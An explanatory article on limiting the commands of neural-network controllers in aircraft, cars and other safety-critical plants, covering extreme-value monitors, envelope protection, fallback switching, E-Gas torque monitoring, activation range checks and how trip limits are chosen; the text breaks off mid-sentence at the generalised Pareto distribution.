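# Limiting the outputs of learned controllers in safety-critical systems: extreme-value monitors and envelope protection

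## What does it mean to bound a learned controller's output?

Output limiting is a safety measure for machines controlled partly by a neural network or another trained program. The network computes commands, such as an elevator angle for an aircraft, an acceleration for a car or a dose for an insulin pump. Engineers place a second, much simpler program between the network and the machine to compare each command with limits they have set. If a command falls outside the limits, this program changes it, replaces it, or disconnects the network and hands control to something else. Engineers rely on the second program because they can check its short list of comparisons completely, which they cannot do for a large network.

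### The control loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a car or a patient's blood glucose. Its state is the set of variables that describe it at a given moment, such as speed, position or temperature. Sensors measure parts of the state, and a controller computes a command from the measurements. Actuators (motors, valves, hydraulic cylinders) turn the command into a physical effect, which changes the state. The cycle then repeats, often many times a second.

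Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, write the loop in the usual notation of control theory. With x for the state and u for the command, the plant obeys

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is what the plant does on its own, and g(x) is how strongly a command acts in that state. A controller is a rule k that assigns a command to every state, so that u = k(x). An engineer writes this rule for a conventional controller, while a learned controller acquires it through training on data or trial and error. The equation also shows that a command's safety depends on the state and on how long the command lasts, because the same u has different effects in different states and those effects accumulate over time.

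### Why a network may produce an extreme command

When a learned controller receives input unlike its training data, it may issue a much larger command than any that occurred in training, because training constrains the network's response only near the examples in the data. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term "distribution shift" for a mismatch between the training data and the data that arrive in service. This mismatch can arise because the training data left out some operating conditions, because engineers generated the data in a simulator that differs from reality, or because situations that were rare in training become common.

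Hardware errors are another cause. A stray particle can flip a bit in a processor, and if the bit is a high-order one, the number it belongs to changes greatly. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, used software to inject such faults into neural networks. In one run, a single fault changed a driving network's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. The faulty angle is smaller in magnitude, so a symmetric limit that allowed the correct angle would also have allowed the faulty one. A limit on how much the angle may change between steps could have flagged it. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) describes a search for the individual bits in a driver-assistance network's stored weights that, when flipped, cause large deviations in acceleration and lane position.

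A network's design affects how large an error in its output can become. Many networks pass their intermediate values through a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has no upper bound. The function tanh always returns a value between −1 and 1, so a network that uses it in the last layer can only produce commands within a known range. However, a corrupted network can still hold the command near one end of that range. Engineers call a rapid, sustained command towards one extreme of an actuator's travel a hardover, and it is dangerous in many plants.

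Arithmetic errors, such as division by zero or overflow, can also leave the network with an output that is not a valid number. Finally, the learned rule itself may be unstable. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can find very effective controllers for complicated plants, but the National Academies warn that these controllers may behave unstably and cause crashes. An unstable controller overcorrects, so each command causes a larger deviation, which calls for a larger command in the opposite direction. If a component keeps adjusting its weights during operation, the adjustments can diverge in a similar way.

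Testing reduces these risks but does not eliminate them. A conventional component has a written specification that covers every input, but a learned component is specified by its training examples, and nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and other sensor readings. Engineers can mathematically prove some properties of some networks, but according to the National Academies, methods for certifying robustness do not scale to large networks, so engineers verify those by testing. The tests assume that the data contain all the important ways future inputs will vary, and engineers cannot check that assumption before the system is in use.

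The permitted failure rate is also so low that it is hard to verify by testing. Chen and colleagues cite a ceiling of one failure per hundred million hours of operation from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for road-vehicle electronics. A thousand test cars driving day and night would take more than eleven years to cover that many hours, and the result would not automatically apply to the next version of the network.

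### Three different limits

"Keeping the system within limits" can refer to the command, to the plant or to the conditions of use.

A limit on the command defines the output envelope, the set of commands that the limiter lets through. For a single number, the envelope is an interval, sometimes with a cap on how fast the number may change. An extreme-value monitor flags a command that is too large, too small, changing too fast or not a valid number. The similarly named extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how large rare values are likely to be, such as the highest flood in a century. An engineer may use the theory to choose the monitor's thresholds, but the monitor itself only compares numbers with those thresholds.

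A limit on the plant defines the state envelope, the set of states that count as acceptable. Singletary and colleagues describe this set with a function h that is zero or positive in acceptable states and negative in all others. For an altitude floor, h could be the aircraft's height above the floor. The boundary is often more complicated. An aircraft's load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, measured in g. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives its permitted minimum and maximum as functions of airspeed, so a load factor that is acceptable at one speed may be unacceptable at another.

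A plant can be inside its state envelope and still be unable to stay there. For example, an aircraft diving steeply ten metres above its altitude floor is inside the envelope, but no available command will keep it there. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which some permitted sequence of commands keeps the plant inside the state envelope from then on. Computing the safe set is much harder than writing down the state envelope, because it depends on the plant's dynamics and the strength of the actuators.

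A limit on inputs restricts the conditions in which the learned component may be used. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the operational domain, the conditions for which a whole AI-based system is designed, from the operational design domain, the conditions for which its learned component is designed. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) applied both definitions to a small unmanned aircraft that stood in for an air taxi and used an onboard network to find people on the landing site. The aircraft could fly between 0 and 100 m at up to 15 m/s, but the network's domain covered only 20 to 50 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, because people take up only a few pixels at greater heights and speed blurs the image. The team based these values on the available training data and engineering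 judgment. It also compared the brightness and other properties of each image with their distribution in the training images to detect out-of-distribution input.

Suppose the aircraft is flying at 70 m. Its state is acceptable, but the network is working outside the conditions it was built for. The network's commands may still be ordinary, in which case a check on them would not detect the problem.

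### Envelope protection for pilots

Aviation faced the problem of limiting a capable but fallible controller, the human pilot, long before neural networks flew aircraft. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes, loads and angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) within which an aircraft remains controllable and structurally sound. Outside it, the wing may stall or the airframe may break.

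In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the input from the pilot or autopilot and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the control surfaces, so they can also alter a command before it reaches the actuators. Airbus (2023) says it widely introduced digital fly-by-wire on its commercial aircraft with the A320 in 1988, and extended envelope protection to all the critical limits: angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank, load factor and low energy. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers raise the nose only as far as the angle-of-attack limit allows. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft with such protection, but this is the manufacturer's own figure, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other respects.

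The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no rule for such a system, so it wrote *Special Conditions* for the A320, effective 15 December 1988. These do not require a load-factor limiter, but any limiter must let the pilot reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. Pilots must still be able to roll to 65 degrees in an emergency. If turbulence or a sharp manoeuvre carries the aircraft past a limit, the aircraft must remain safe to fly. A failed sensor must not tighten a limit so far that the pilot can no longer manoeuvre. One commenter wanted pilots to be able to override the limits. The FAA replied that the chosen values were broad enough for safe manoeuvring and that the A320 drops its protections after certain failures. Boeing later designed the 777 so that crews can override its limits by applying extra force to the controls.

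A limiter can create hazards of its own because it has power over the aircraft. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR describe envelope protection as a means of preventing pilots from "inadvertently or intentionally" exceeding flight parameters, and acknowledge that it can also restrict the aircraft's manoeuvrability. All six requirements are prohibitions. For example, the protection must not unduly limit manoeuvring or hinder recovery from an abnormal attitude.

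### From pilots to networks

A limiter can apply the same calculation to a command whether it comes from a human pilot or a network. Singletary and colleagues built such a filter for commands from "a human operator or AI agent" and tested it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The filter blends the incoming command with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It leaves the command unchanged when the aircraft is well inside the safe set, then gives the backup manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears the boundary, up to complete control. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within limits on load, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human pilot gave the commands in those flights, so the results are direct evidence about the filter and the aircraft but only indirect evidence about networks.

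Envelope protection is acceptable in a cockpit partly because the pilot receives cues about the limits and can respond to them. The 1988 conditions call for a distinct feel in the stick if the limiter allows loads beyond the structural design limit, and for an alert to the crew when failures change the limits. A network receives no such information unless engineers make it an input and train the network to use it.

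The larger difference appears when the protection is lost. Airbus notes that some or all protections may be unavailable after certain multiple failures, but an airliner still has two trained pilots at the controls. If a monitor disconnects a network (a trip), a fallback controller has to be ready to take over, either a simpler, trusted program or an attentive person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the classical form of this arrangement, known as Simplex. The learned controller proposes high-performance behaviour, and a monitor can transfer control of the plant to a verified safe controller. Verifying the safe controller is feasible because it need not perform as well as the learned one. Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor supervises an untrusted controller during operation.

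Mechanisms that bound a learned controller's output differ in what they check. Even those that enforce a limit on the system's state must do so by acting on the command, because only commands reach the actuators.

| Mechanism | What it limits | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value monitor | Command | Flags the command; a trip may follow |
| Clamp or rate limiter | Command | Substitutes a permitted value |
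| Proof of a network's output range | Command | Establishes a bound before use |
| Flight envelope protection | State | Alters the pilot's or autopilot's command |
| Control barrier function (a formula that grades how close the state is to the edge of the safe set) | State | Alters the command near the edge |
| Simplex switching | State | Hands control to the fallback controller |
| Operational design domain monitor, out-of-distribution check | Input | Flags conditions in which the component's output is not to be relied on |

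It also matters where in the control loop a limiter acts. Most designs with control barrier functions alter the command sent to the actuators. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* that this can change how a carefully designed flight controller behaves and weaken its guarantees. They instead alter the reference, which is the target the flight controller tries to follow, and leave the controller itself unchanged.

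### A car and an obstacle

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. At each control step, a neural network outputs an acceleration, with negative numbers for braking, and a limiter clamps it to between −6 and +2 m/s². The limiter changes an output of −9 to −6 and an output of +30 to +2, but leaves an output of +1 unchanged.

The output envelope is the acceleration interval from −6 to +2. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the state envelope contains every state in which that distance is greater than zero. The input domain might be dry roads in daylight, and the car is inside it. If the limiter never lets an acceleration outside the interval reach the brakes or the engine, does clamping the output prevent a collision?

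## How does a monitor catch an extreme output, and what does it do next?

Clamping alone does not prevent the collision, because it only rules out accelerations outside the permitted interval, such as +30 m/s². An output of +1 m/s² is permitted at every step and still drives the car into the obstacle. A practical monitor therefore runs several checks on each command, including some that compare it with earlier commands or with a second calculation.

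### The checks in order

The following pseudocode monitors the car's acceleration command 20 times a second. The network's output is u, and r is the acceleration a simple braking formula gives for the measured speed and distance. Accelerations are in m/s², and the numbers are illustrative.

```
every 50 ms:
    u, age = newest network output and its age
    r = acceleration from the braking formula

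    if u is not a finite number or age > 50 ms:
        bad = true
        target = last_sent               # hold the last value
    else:
        bad = u < -6 or u > 2            # magnitude
              or |u - last_sent| > 2     # rate of change
              or |u - r| > 3             # reference
        target = u

    if bad: bad_steps = bad_steps + 1    # persistence
    else:   bad_steps = 0
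    if bad_steps >= 3: tripped = true    # stays true until reset
    if tripped: target = r               # fallback

    command = target, clamped to [-6, 2]
              and to [last_sent - 2, last_sent + 2]
    send command
    last_sent = command
```

Processors represent the result of an undefined operation, such as zero divided by zero, as NaN ("not a number"), and an overflow as infinity. The monitor must test for these values first, because every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false. A monitor that only tested whether u was below −6 or above 2 would let a NaN through. The age test is needed because a network computer that has crashed or fallen behind may leave its last output in memory, where it looks like any other number. The software platform of AUTOSAR, a car-industry partnership, includes features that protect against such timing violations. Neither test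 detects a wrong output that is finite and arrives on time.

The magnitude check catches an output of +30, whatever caused it. It misses every error inside the interval, including a hardover to +2.

The rate check catches sudden jumps within the interval, such as the steering error that Chen and colleagues caused with a single fault. The monitor compares u with the last command it sent, because a comparison with the network's previous output would flag a hardover only at the moment of the jump. The allowed window therefore moves with the command, as in the floating limiter that NASA flew with a neural network. The check misses slow drift, so an output that rises by 0.1 per step crosses the whole interval in four seconds without triggering it.

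The monitor counts consecutive flagged steps to distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting fault. Suppose a child runs into the road and the network's output goes from 0 to −6. The rate check flags two steps, while the monitor sends −2 and then −4. At the next step the difference is only 2, so the command passes and the count returns to zero. An output stuck at +30 fails the magnitude check every time and causes a trip at the third step. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, justify this distinction by arguing that a single wrong output rarely causes harm in a system without single points of failure, but a persistent error leaves time for other failures to occur alongside it. A counter that resets after every good step misses a fault that appears on alternate steps. The monitor can catch such a fault by counting bad steps in a sliding window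 and tripping at, for example, three out of the last ten. Kaakai and Raffi also propose using a window of recent outputs to detect oscillation, and extrapolating the trend to flag an output that is about to leave its range.

The reference check can catch a wrong command that is in range and changes smoothly. Hübener, Luckner and Weber (2024), in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, tested this idea in a simulated regional jet with conventional, not learned, control software. Three of their monitor's 24 checks compared the elevator, aileron and rudder commands with those of a much simpler backup control law. Others tested whether the aircraft had exceeded a limit on speed, load or attitude, or whether it responded plausibly to the pilot. One tripped if the pilot moved the stick more than halfway to one side but the aircraft rolled at less than 3.4 degrees per second.

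The team injected 26 kinds of fault in 857 test runs. When commands ran away towards an extreme, comparing them with the backup law detected the fault significantly earlier than checking limits on the aircraft's state, because a command changes before the aircraft does. Frozen commands were harder to detect because a frozen value is valid, in range and constant. The full monitor caught a frozen elevator command in 92% of runs, but no single check caught more than 58%, and the elevator comparison did not contribute. When the software wrongly activated its pitch-angle protection, and so stopped responding to the pilot's pitch commands, the monitor detected the fault in only 37.5% of runs. A tighter tolerance on the elevator comparison would have caught more of these cases but caused more false alarms.

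Engineers use a network because it performs better than a simple formula, so they expect the two outputs to differ. A reference check with a tolerance tight enough to catch small errors therefore blocks some of the network's better decisions. The check also fails when both calculations rely on the same faulty sensor. If the car's distance sensor does not register the obstacle, u and r will be close to each other and both wrong.

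### Responses to a violation

The mildest response is to clamp the command to the nearest permitted value, which leaves the network in control and suits short excursions. If the command is in the wrong direction, clamping reduces the error but doesn't correct it. For example, an acceleration command of +30 in front of an obstacle becomes +2, and the car still accelerates. Clamping also can't repair a NaN, which has no nearest permitted value.

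When an output is missing or invalid, a monitor can hold the last good value for a step or two, because most plants change little in that time. Holding it longer freezes the command. Hübener and colleagues found that a frozen elevator or aileron command could be catastrophic in at least one of their flight conditions, so a monitor needs a time limit on holding.

A fixed default is safer if one value is acceptable in every state. *Development of ASIL D double rear electric drivetrain* (Palazzetti, 2022) describes an electric car with a separate motor for each rear wheel (ASIL D is the strictest safety grade for car electronics). After a serious fault, the system brings the torque at the wheels close to zero. To do this, the electronics must either disconnect the motor's windings or short-circuit them, depending on the motor's speed. An aircraft has no equivalent default because the elevator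 angle needed for level flight varies with speed and loading.

Switching to a fallback controller can handle a lasting fault in such a plant, provided that the fallback is ready and its own inputs are sound. Hübener and colleagues assume a backup control law simple enough for engineers to prove error-free.

The designer must decide whether the network may regain control after a trip. If it does so as soon as its output looks normal, an intermittent fault can switch the plant back and forth between the network and the fallback. A latch prevents this by keeping the fallback in control until someone resets the system. In Palazzetti's drivetrain, the near-zero torque lasts until the driver switches the car off.

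Latching makes a false trip more serious. Hübener and colleagues ran 1,348 tests without faults, using aggressive manoeuvres, gusts and turbulence. The rudder comparison caused no false alarms in normal operation, but caused them in 16.9% of tests with a severe gust that an aircraft meets about once in 70,000 flight hours. That is about 2.4 false trips per million flight hours, within the team's upper limit of 10 but far above its target of 0.1. The team suggests warning the pilots and letting them switch manually, because they would know whether they had just flown through a gust. This check is not available on an aircraft without a crew.

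Engineers can combine these responses in stages. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's summary of the monitoring rules for electronic accelerator pedals, lists guidelines that distinguish an "assumed" defect from a "confirmed" one and call for a reaction to each. Shutting down the engine is the last resort. In the article's example, a voltage converter reduces its output at one temperature and switches off at a higher one.

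### Smoothing the handover

The command may jump when control passes to the fallback, because the two controllers rarely compute the same value. A sudden change in torque or elevator angle jolts the plant and may overload it.

The jump can be larger if the fallback adds up past errors, as many controllers do to remove a constant offset. While the fallback runs in the background, its commands have no effect on the plant, so the errors persist and the sum keeps growing. At handover, the fallback may then issue an extreme command itself. Engineers prevent this by continually adjusting the sum so that the fallback's output matches the command in force, a technique called bumpless transfer.

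They can also limit the rate of change, as the pseudocode does, or blend the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × last accepted command + λ × fallback command

Here λ rises from 0 to 1 over several steps. The filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62 avoids an abrupt switch by blending in its backup manoeuvre before the aircraft reaches the limit. Under the E-Gas guidelines, designers should also avoid discontinuous transitions when the system returns to normal operation. However, smoothing delays the fallback's full effect, and some faults leave little time for that delay.

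### The time available

A monitor prevents harm only if it meets a timing condition:

detection time + reaction time < fault tolerance time

Detection time runs from the start of the fault to the trip, and reaction time from the trip to the moment the fallback's command takes full effect. Together they must fit within the fault tolerance time, which ends when the fallback can no longer keep the plant inside its state envelope, often well before any damage occurs. For engines, *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) requires the system to detect unintended acceleration and bring the torque to a controllable level within the fault tolerance time.

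Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network outputs 0 when it should be braking at −6 m/s². The reference check flags every step, so the monitor trips after 0.15 s. If the brakes take another 0.35 s to reach full force, the total delay is 0.5 s. Stopping from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 m. If the fault begins 50 m from the obstacle, the car can coast for about 0.8 s before it must brake fully, so the monitor acts in time. At 40 m it can coast for only about 0.3 s, so it hits the obstacle even though the monitor worked as designed.

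*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) gives the example of a camera system that processes ten images a second and fails to detect an object. At 20 m/s, a monitor that waits for five images to confirm the error uses up 10 m of braking distance.

A longer confirmation time reduces false trips, but it can disable a check. Hübener and colleagues added confirmation times to several checks that operated only within the normal flight envelope. Most of the injected faults pushed the aircraft out of that envelope before the confirmation time had passed, so the checks switched off before they could trip.

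### Torque monitoring in engine controllers

Cars already use a conventional version of this arrangement. An electronic accelerator pedal has no mechanical link to the engine, so a software or processor fault could make the car accelerate by itself. A working group of the German car industry association VDA standardised a three-level defence called E-Gas. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) dates its use in drive-by-wire systems to the 1990s.

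Level 1 is the ordinary control software, which reads the pedal and runs the engine. Level 2 separately calculates the permissible torque and compares it with the torque the engine actually delivers. If the actual torque is too high, Level 2 starts the error response. Level 3 tests the processor that runs the other two levels. A separate chip sends the processor questions with known answers, and if an answer is wrong or late, independent hardware cuts the power to the actuator.

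ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. QM, the class below ASIL A, requires only ordinary quality management. In Palazzetti's drivetrain, Level 1 is QM, while Levels 2 and 3 are ASIL D. The complicated Level 1 software can follow a normal development process because the much smaller monitor has to meet the safety requirement.

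ASIL D requires the hardware to detect more than 99% of the faults that could cause harm on their own. It also requires software tests to show that every condition in every decision can change that decision's result. These tests are feasible for a monitor, which makes only a handful of comparisons. They would reveal little about how a network behaves, because its code is mostly multiplications and additions, with few decisions. Developers also have fewer opportunities to introduce errors in a short monitor.

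The split between levels works only if the monitor is independent of the controller, since one fault could otherwise disable both. Putting the monitor on its own processor gives the clearest separation. A patent application, *Monitoring Concept in a Control Device* (2012), describes a physically separate monitoring computer with two monitoring units that are independent of each other. Many designs instead run Levels 1 and 2 on one chip. Texas Instruments suggests running them on two different processing units of its microcontroller and using an external device for Level 3. On a shared chip, memory protection must stop Level 1 from overwriting the monitor's data. Palazzetti's safety software also runs on a "lockstep" core, which executes each instruction twice in parallel and compares the results.

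Sensors and power supplies can also be a common cause of failure. The E-Gas summary recommends duplicate sensors with different response curves, separate wiring and separate supplies, so that a single electrical fault does not shift both readings the same way. Palazzetti's system has a redundant power supply and dedicated hardware that can remove the torque even if the control logic has failed. E-Gas also requires a test of the shut-off paths in every driving cycle, because a broken switch might otherwise go unnoticed until it has to operate.

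Separate hardware does not protect against a mistake in the requirements. Airliners often run two differently written programs and compare their outputs, but Hübener and colleagues point out that both programs usually implement the same requirements. If those are wrong, both programs make the same error and their outputs still match. The team therefore wrote separate requirements for its monitor.

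Texas Instruments (2023) considers E-Gas suitable for other applications as long as their faults can be diagnosed and their time constraints met. The difficulty with learned components is deciding what Level 2 should calculate. The pedal position gives a simple upper bound on engine torque, but no comparably simple formula gives the permissible steering angle on a busy street.

### Range checks inside the network

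A monitor at the output can detect an error only after the whole network has processed it. Activation range supervision places checks between the network's layers that limit the intermediate values, or activations, to stop hardware bit errors from spreading.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. In numbers smaller than 2, the highest exponent bit is 0. If a stray particle flips it to 1, the number grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶. Later layers in the network multiply and add this value, which spreads the error. Flips in the fraction bits change the number much less.

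Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested range checks on three image classifiers: ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They passed about 143,000 training images through the networks and recorded the largest activation at each checkpoint. They used these maxima, which ranged from about 1 to 360, as the limits. When there were no faults, none of the test images produced activations above the limits, so the checks did not reduce the networks' normal accuracy.

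The team then flipped random bits, one per image. About 2% of flips in the stored weights changed a correct classification into a wrong one, and the range checks flagged about 99% or more of those cases. The checks performed similarly for flips in the activations but raised more unnecessary alarms. In VGG-16, nearly a fifth of the alarms for activation flips came when the classification was still correct.

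Geissler and colleagues also compared ways of repairing the flagged values. One, taken from Chen and colleagues, clamps an excessive value to the limit, while another sets it to zero. The table gives the share of images that a network misclassified because of ten simultaneous bit flips. The team flipped only sign and exponent bits, which causes errors about four times as often as flipping bits chosen from all 32.

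| Network and location of the faults | No protection | Clamp to limit | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weights | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, weights | 65.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet, weights | 62.4% | 54.9% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50, activations | 37.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, activations | 40.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, activations | 31.9% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Clamping works well for faulty activations but poorly for faulty weights in two of the networks. This is probably because one faulty weight affects many activations at once, and clamping leaves them all at the highest value seen in training, which is still a strong false signal. Setting them to zero removes that signal. A more elaborate method that estimates which bit flipped and restores a plausible value did about as well as setting values to zero. The result does not carry over directly to the network's output, because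 an actuator may treat zero as a consequential command.

With ten faulty weights, 22% of VGG-16 runs and 26% of AlexNet runs produced a NaN or infinity, and range limits did not lower these rates. Geissler and colleagues assume that the system can repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback when this happens, so the system still needs the validity check at the output.

The team also retrained ResNet-50 to classify road users in traffic-camera images. They counted an error as dangerous if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example by classifying a pedestrian as a car or as background. Ten faulty weights caused errors in 33.1% of images and dangerous errors in 12.0%. Clamping reduced the dangerous errors to 1.5%, and setting values to zero reduced them to 0.0%.

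These experiments tested simulated bit flips in image classifiers, not controllers. A range check also cannot correct a network that has learned the wrong behaviour.

### Detecting errors of ordinary size

Some monitors instead use recorded activation ranges to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) reviews such methods alongside monitors of inputs and outputs. In one such method, an activation outside its recorded range raises an alarm about the image, even if the hardware is working correctly.

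A monitor that checks each neuron against its own range can miss unusual combinations of values. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two neurons whose values normally rise and fall together. If one is high while the other is low, both may be within range even though that combination never occurred in training. A monitor can catch this by measuring how far the combination lies from the training data, accounting for the correlation between the neurons.

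Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. Checks on outputs are simple and need no access to the network's interior, but they can miss the confident wrong answers that networks often give in unfamiliar situations. Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and for about 4,000 of them it assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit. A range check would not catch these errors, because every probability lies between 0 and 1.

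Input monitors could flag such pictures. Kaakai and Raffi tested checks for blur and abnormal brightness on a system that inspects welds at a Renault plant. In an independent evaluation with 11,000 images, the checks caught 90% to 100% of the degraded images, but between a fifth and a third of their alarms were false.

More capable monitors can also lose the simplicity that makes a monitor trustworthy. One of the input monitors in Schotschneider and colleagues' survey is itself a neural network that learns to reconstruct familiar images and raises an alarm when a reconstruction is poor. Its developers would have to show that it is reliable on unfamiliar images, which is the same problem they faced with the network it monitors.

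## How is a fixed limit chosen?

In a real monitor, engineers have to justify limits such as the car's −6 and +2 m/s², which they can find in two ways. They can start from the physical harm and work back to the last point at which the system can still prevent it, or they can record the learned component's normal outputs and set the limit where outputs become very rare. The two methods can give very different limits, because the first depends on what the plant can tolerate and the second on what is unusual for the network.

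### Working back from harm

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a control system can cause harm, including when no part is broken. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to "Have Leash", a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The team did the analysis before designing the system, so it produced requirements but no test results.

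Under the plan, a filter alters any network command that would lead to a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace. Separately, an envelope protection monitor compares quantities such as airspeed, angle of attack, load factor and elevator deflection with fixed limits. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the monitor disconnects the network and the filter and gives control to a safety pilot on board, who can also take over at any time.

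STPA begins with the losses that nobody involved will accept. For Have Leash, these are injury or death, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. The team then listed six hazards that could lead to these losses: the aircraft might come too close to another aircraft or to terrain, lose control, leave its airspace, manoeuvre hard enough to hurt the pilot or overload the structure, fail to store its data, or fail to carry out the planned test. Each hazard leads to a safety constraint, such as "the aircraft shall maintain control".

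Analysts next diagram the signals that parts of the system send to each other. For each signal, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if a part sends it in the wrong situation, fails to send it, sends it too early or too late, or sends it for the wrong length of time. For example, if a fault stops the monitor from sending the signal that switches control to the safety pilot after the aircraft has crossed a limit, any of the first four hazards could follow. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the switch to default to pilot control when the monitor is faulty. If sensor noise triggers the signal too early, the test ends without its data. To prevent this, they call for training the network to stay within the monitor's limits even when its measurements are noisy.

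This analysis shows which quantities need limits but does not give values for those limits. Hobbs and colleagues do not specify how much margin the filter needs inside the monitor's limits to avoid frequent handovers to the pilot, and they leave the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections to the design stage.

Some risks do not suit a hard limit. Flying quickly through the lead aircraft's jet wash may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. The team therefore made avoiding the jet wash a "soft" constraint, which shapes the network's training but does not cause a trip.

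### The margin budget

After choosing which quantity to limit, engineers find the level at which harm starts and subtract a margin for whatever could go wrong between the monitor tripping and the quantity reaching that level. For example, if a learned controller sets a vessel's heating power and the vessel's seal starts to fail at 120 °C, they would set the temperature limit below 120 °C by that margin.

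| Item | °C |
|---|---|
| Temperature at which harm starts | 120 |
| Sensor error | −2 |
| Rise during detection and shut-off (1.5 °C/s for 3 s) | −4.5 |
| Further rise from heat stored in the heater | −4 |
| Error in the model of the vessel | −3 |
| Trip temperature | 106.5 |

The sensor may read 2 °C too low. The vessel keeps warming while the monitor confirms the fault and the switch cuts the power, then warms a little more because the heater is still hotter than the vessel's contents. In its work with neural networks on aircraft, NASA found a comparable overshoot after a monitor tripped. The last margin allows for errors in the model that engineers used to calculate these two temperature rises.

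The trip temperature also depends on the output envelope. The vessel warms at 1.5 °C/s when the power is at the highest level the limiter allows. If the limiter allowed enough power for 3 °C/s, the vessel would warm by 9 °C during shut-off, and the trip would have to come at 102 °C. Engineers therefore have to choose the trip temperature and the power limit together.

A safe limit can still be impractical. If the process normally runs at 105 °C, it is only 1.5 °C below the trip. That gap is smaller than the sensor error, so false trips are likely. Raising the limit would reduce a margin that the seal may need. Cutting the detection and shut-off time from 3 s to 1 s would move the trip to 109.5 °C without reducing that margin.

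Adding all the margins assumes that every error takes its worst value at the same time. If the sensor error and the model error are random and independent, engineers may combine them as √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 °C instead of 5 °C, which raises the trip to 107.9 °C. Combining them this way is harder to defend if one cause, such as poor calibration, could produce both errors. The budget also assumes the fastest possible rise, even when the vessel is warming slowly. A limit that varies with the state can reduce this extra margin.

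The level at which harm starts has to be determined from the plant, because it can't be inferred from a network's performance. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes simulations of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the distance from the centre line using camera images, and a conventional controller steered. A run counted as a success if the aircraft stayed within a chosen distance of the centre line. Almost no runs succeeded with a threshold of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. Widening the threshold can raise the success rate without changing how the aircraft moves, and if the threshold is too wide, a run counts as a success even when the aircraft leaves the runway.

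### Working from recorded outputs

The second method needs a record of the network's outputs but not a model of the plant. The simplest limit is the largest recorded value, as in Geissler and colleagues' range checks. If the next output comes from the same conditions as n earlier ones, the chance that it exceeds them all is 1/(n + 1). After 100,000 recorded commands, that chance is about one in 100,000. A controller that issues 50 commands a second would exceed such a limit about once every 33 minutes, even if nothing was wrong.

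A rarer limit is a high quantile, the value that a given share of outputs does not exceed. For example, 2,000 of the 100,000 commands lie above the 98% quantile. Engineers can read that quantile directly from the record, but they have to extrapolate to find the value that only one command in a million exceeds, because 100,000 commands include on average only 0.1 such commands.

Extreme value theory provides a way to choose a fixed limit. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces the theory to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Afterwards, scientists had to work out how high a dike must be for waves to overtop it only very rarely.

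The usual method today is called peaks over threshold. Engineers choose a high starting threshold t and keep only the outputs above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which these outputs exceed t approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution if t is high enough:

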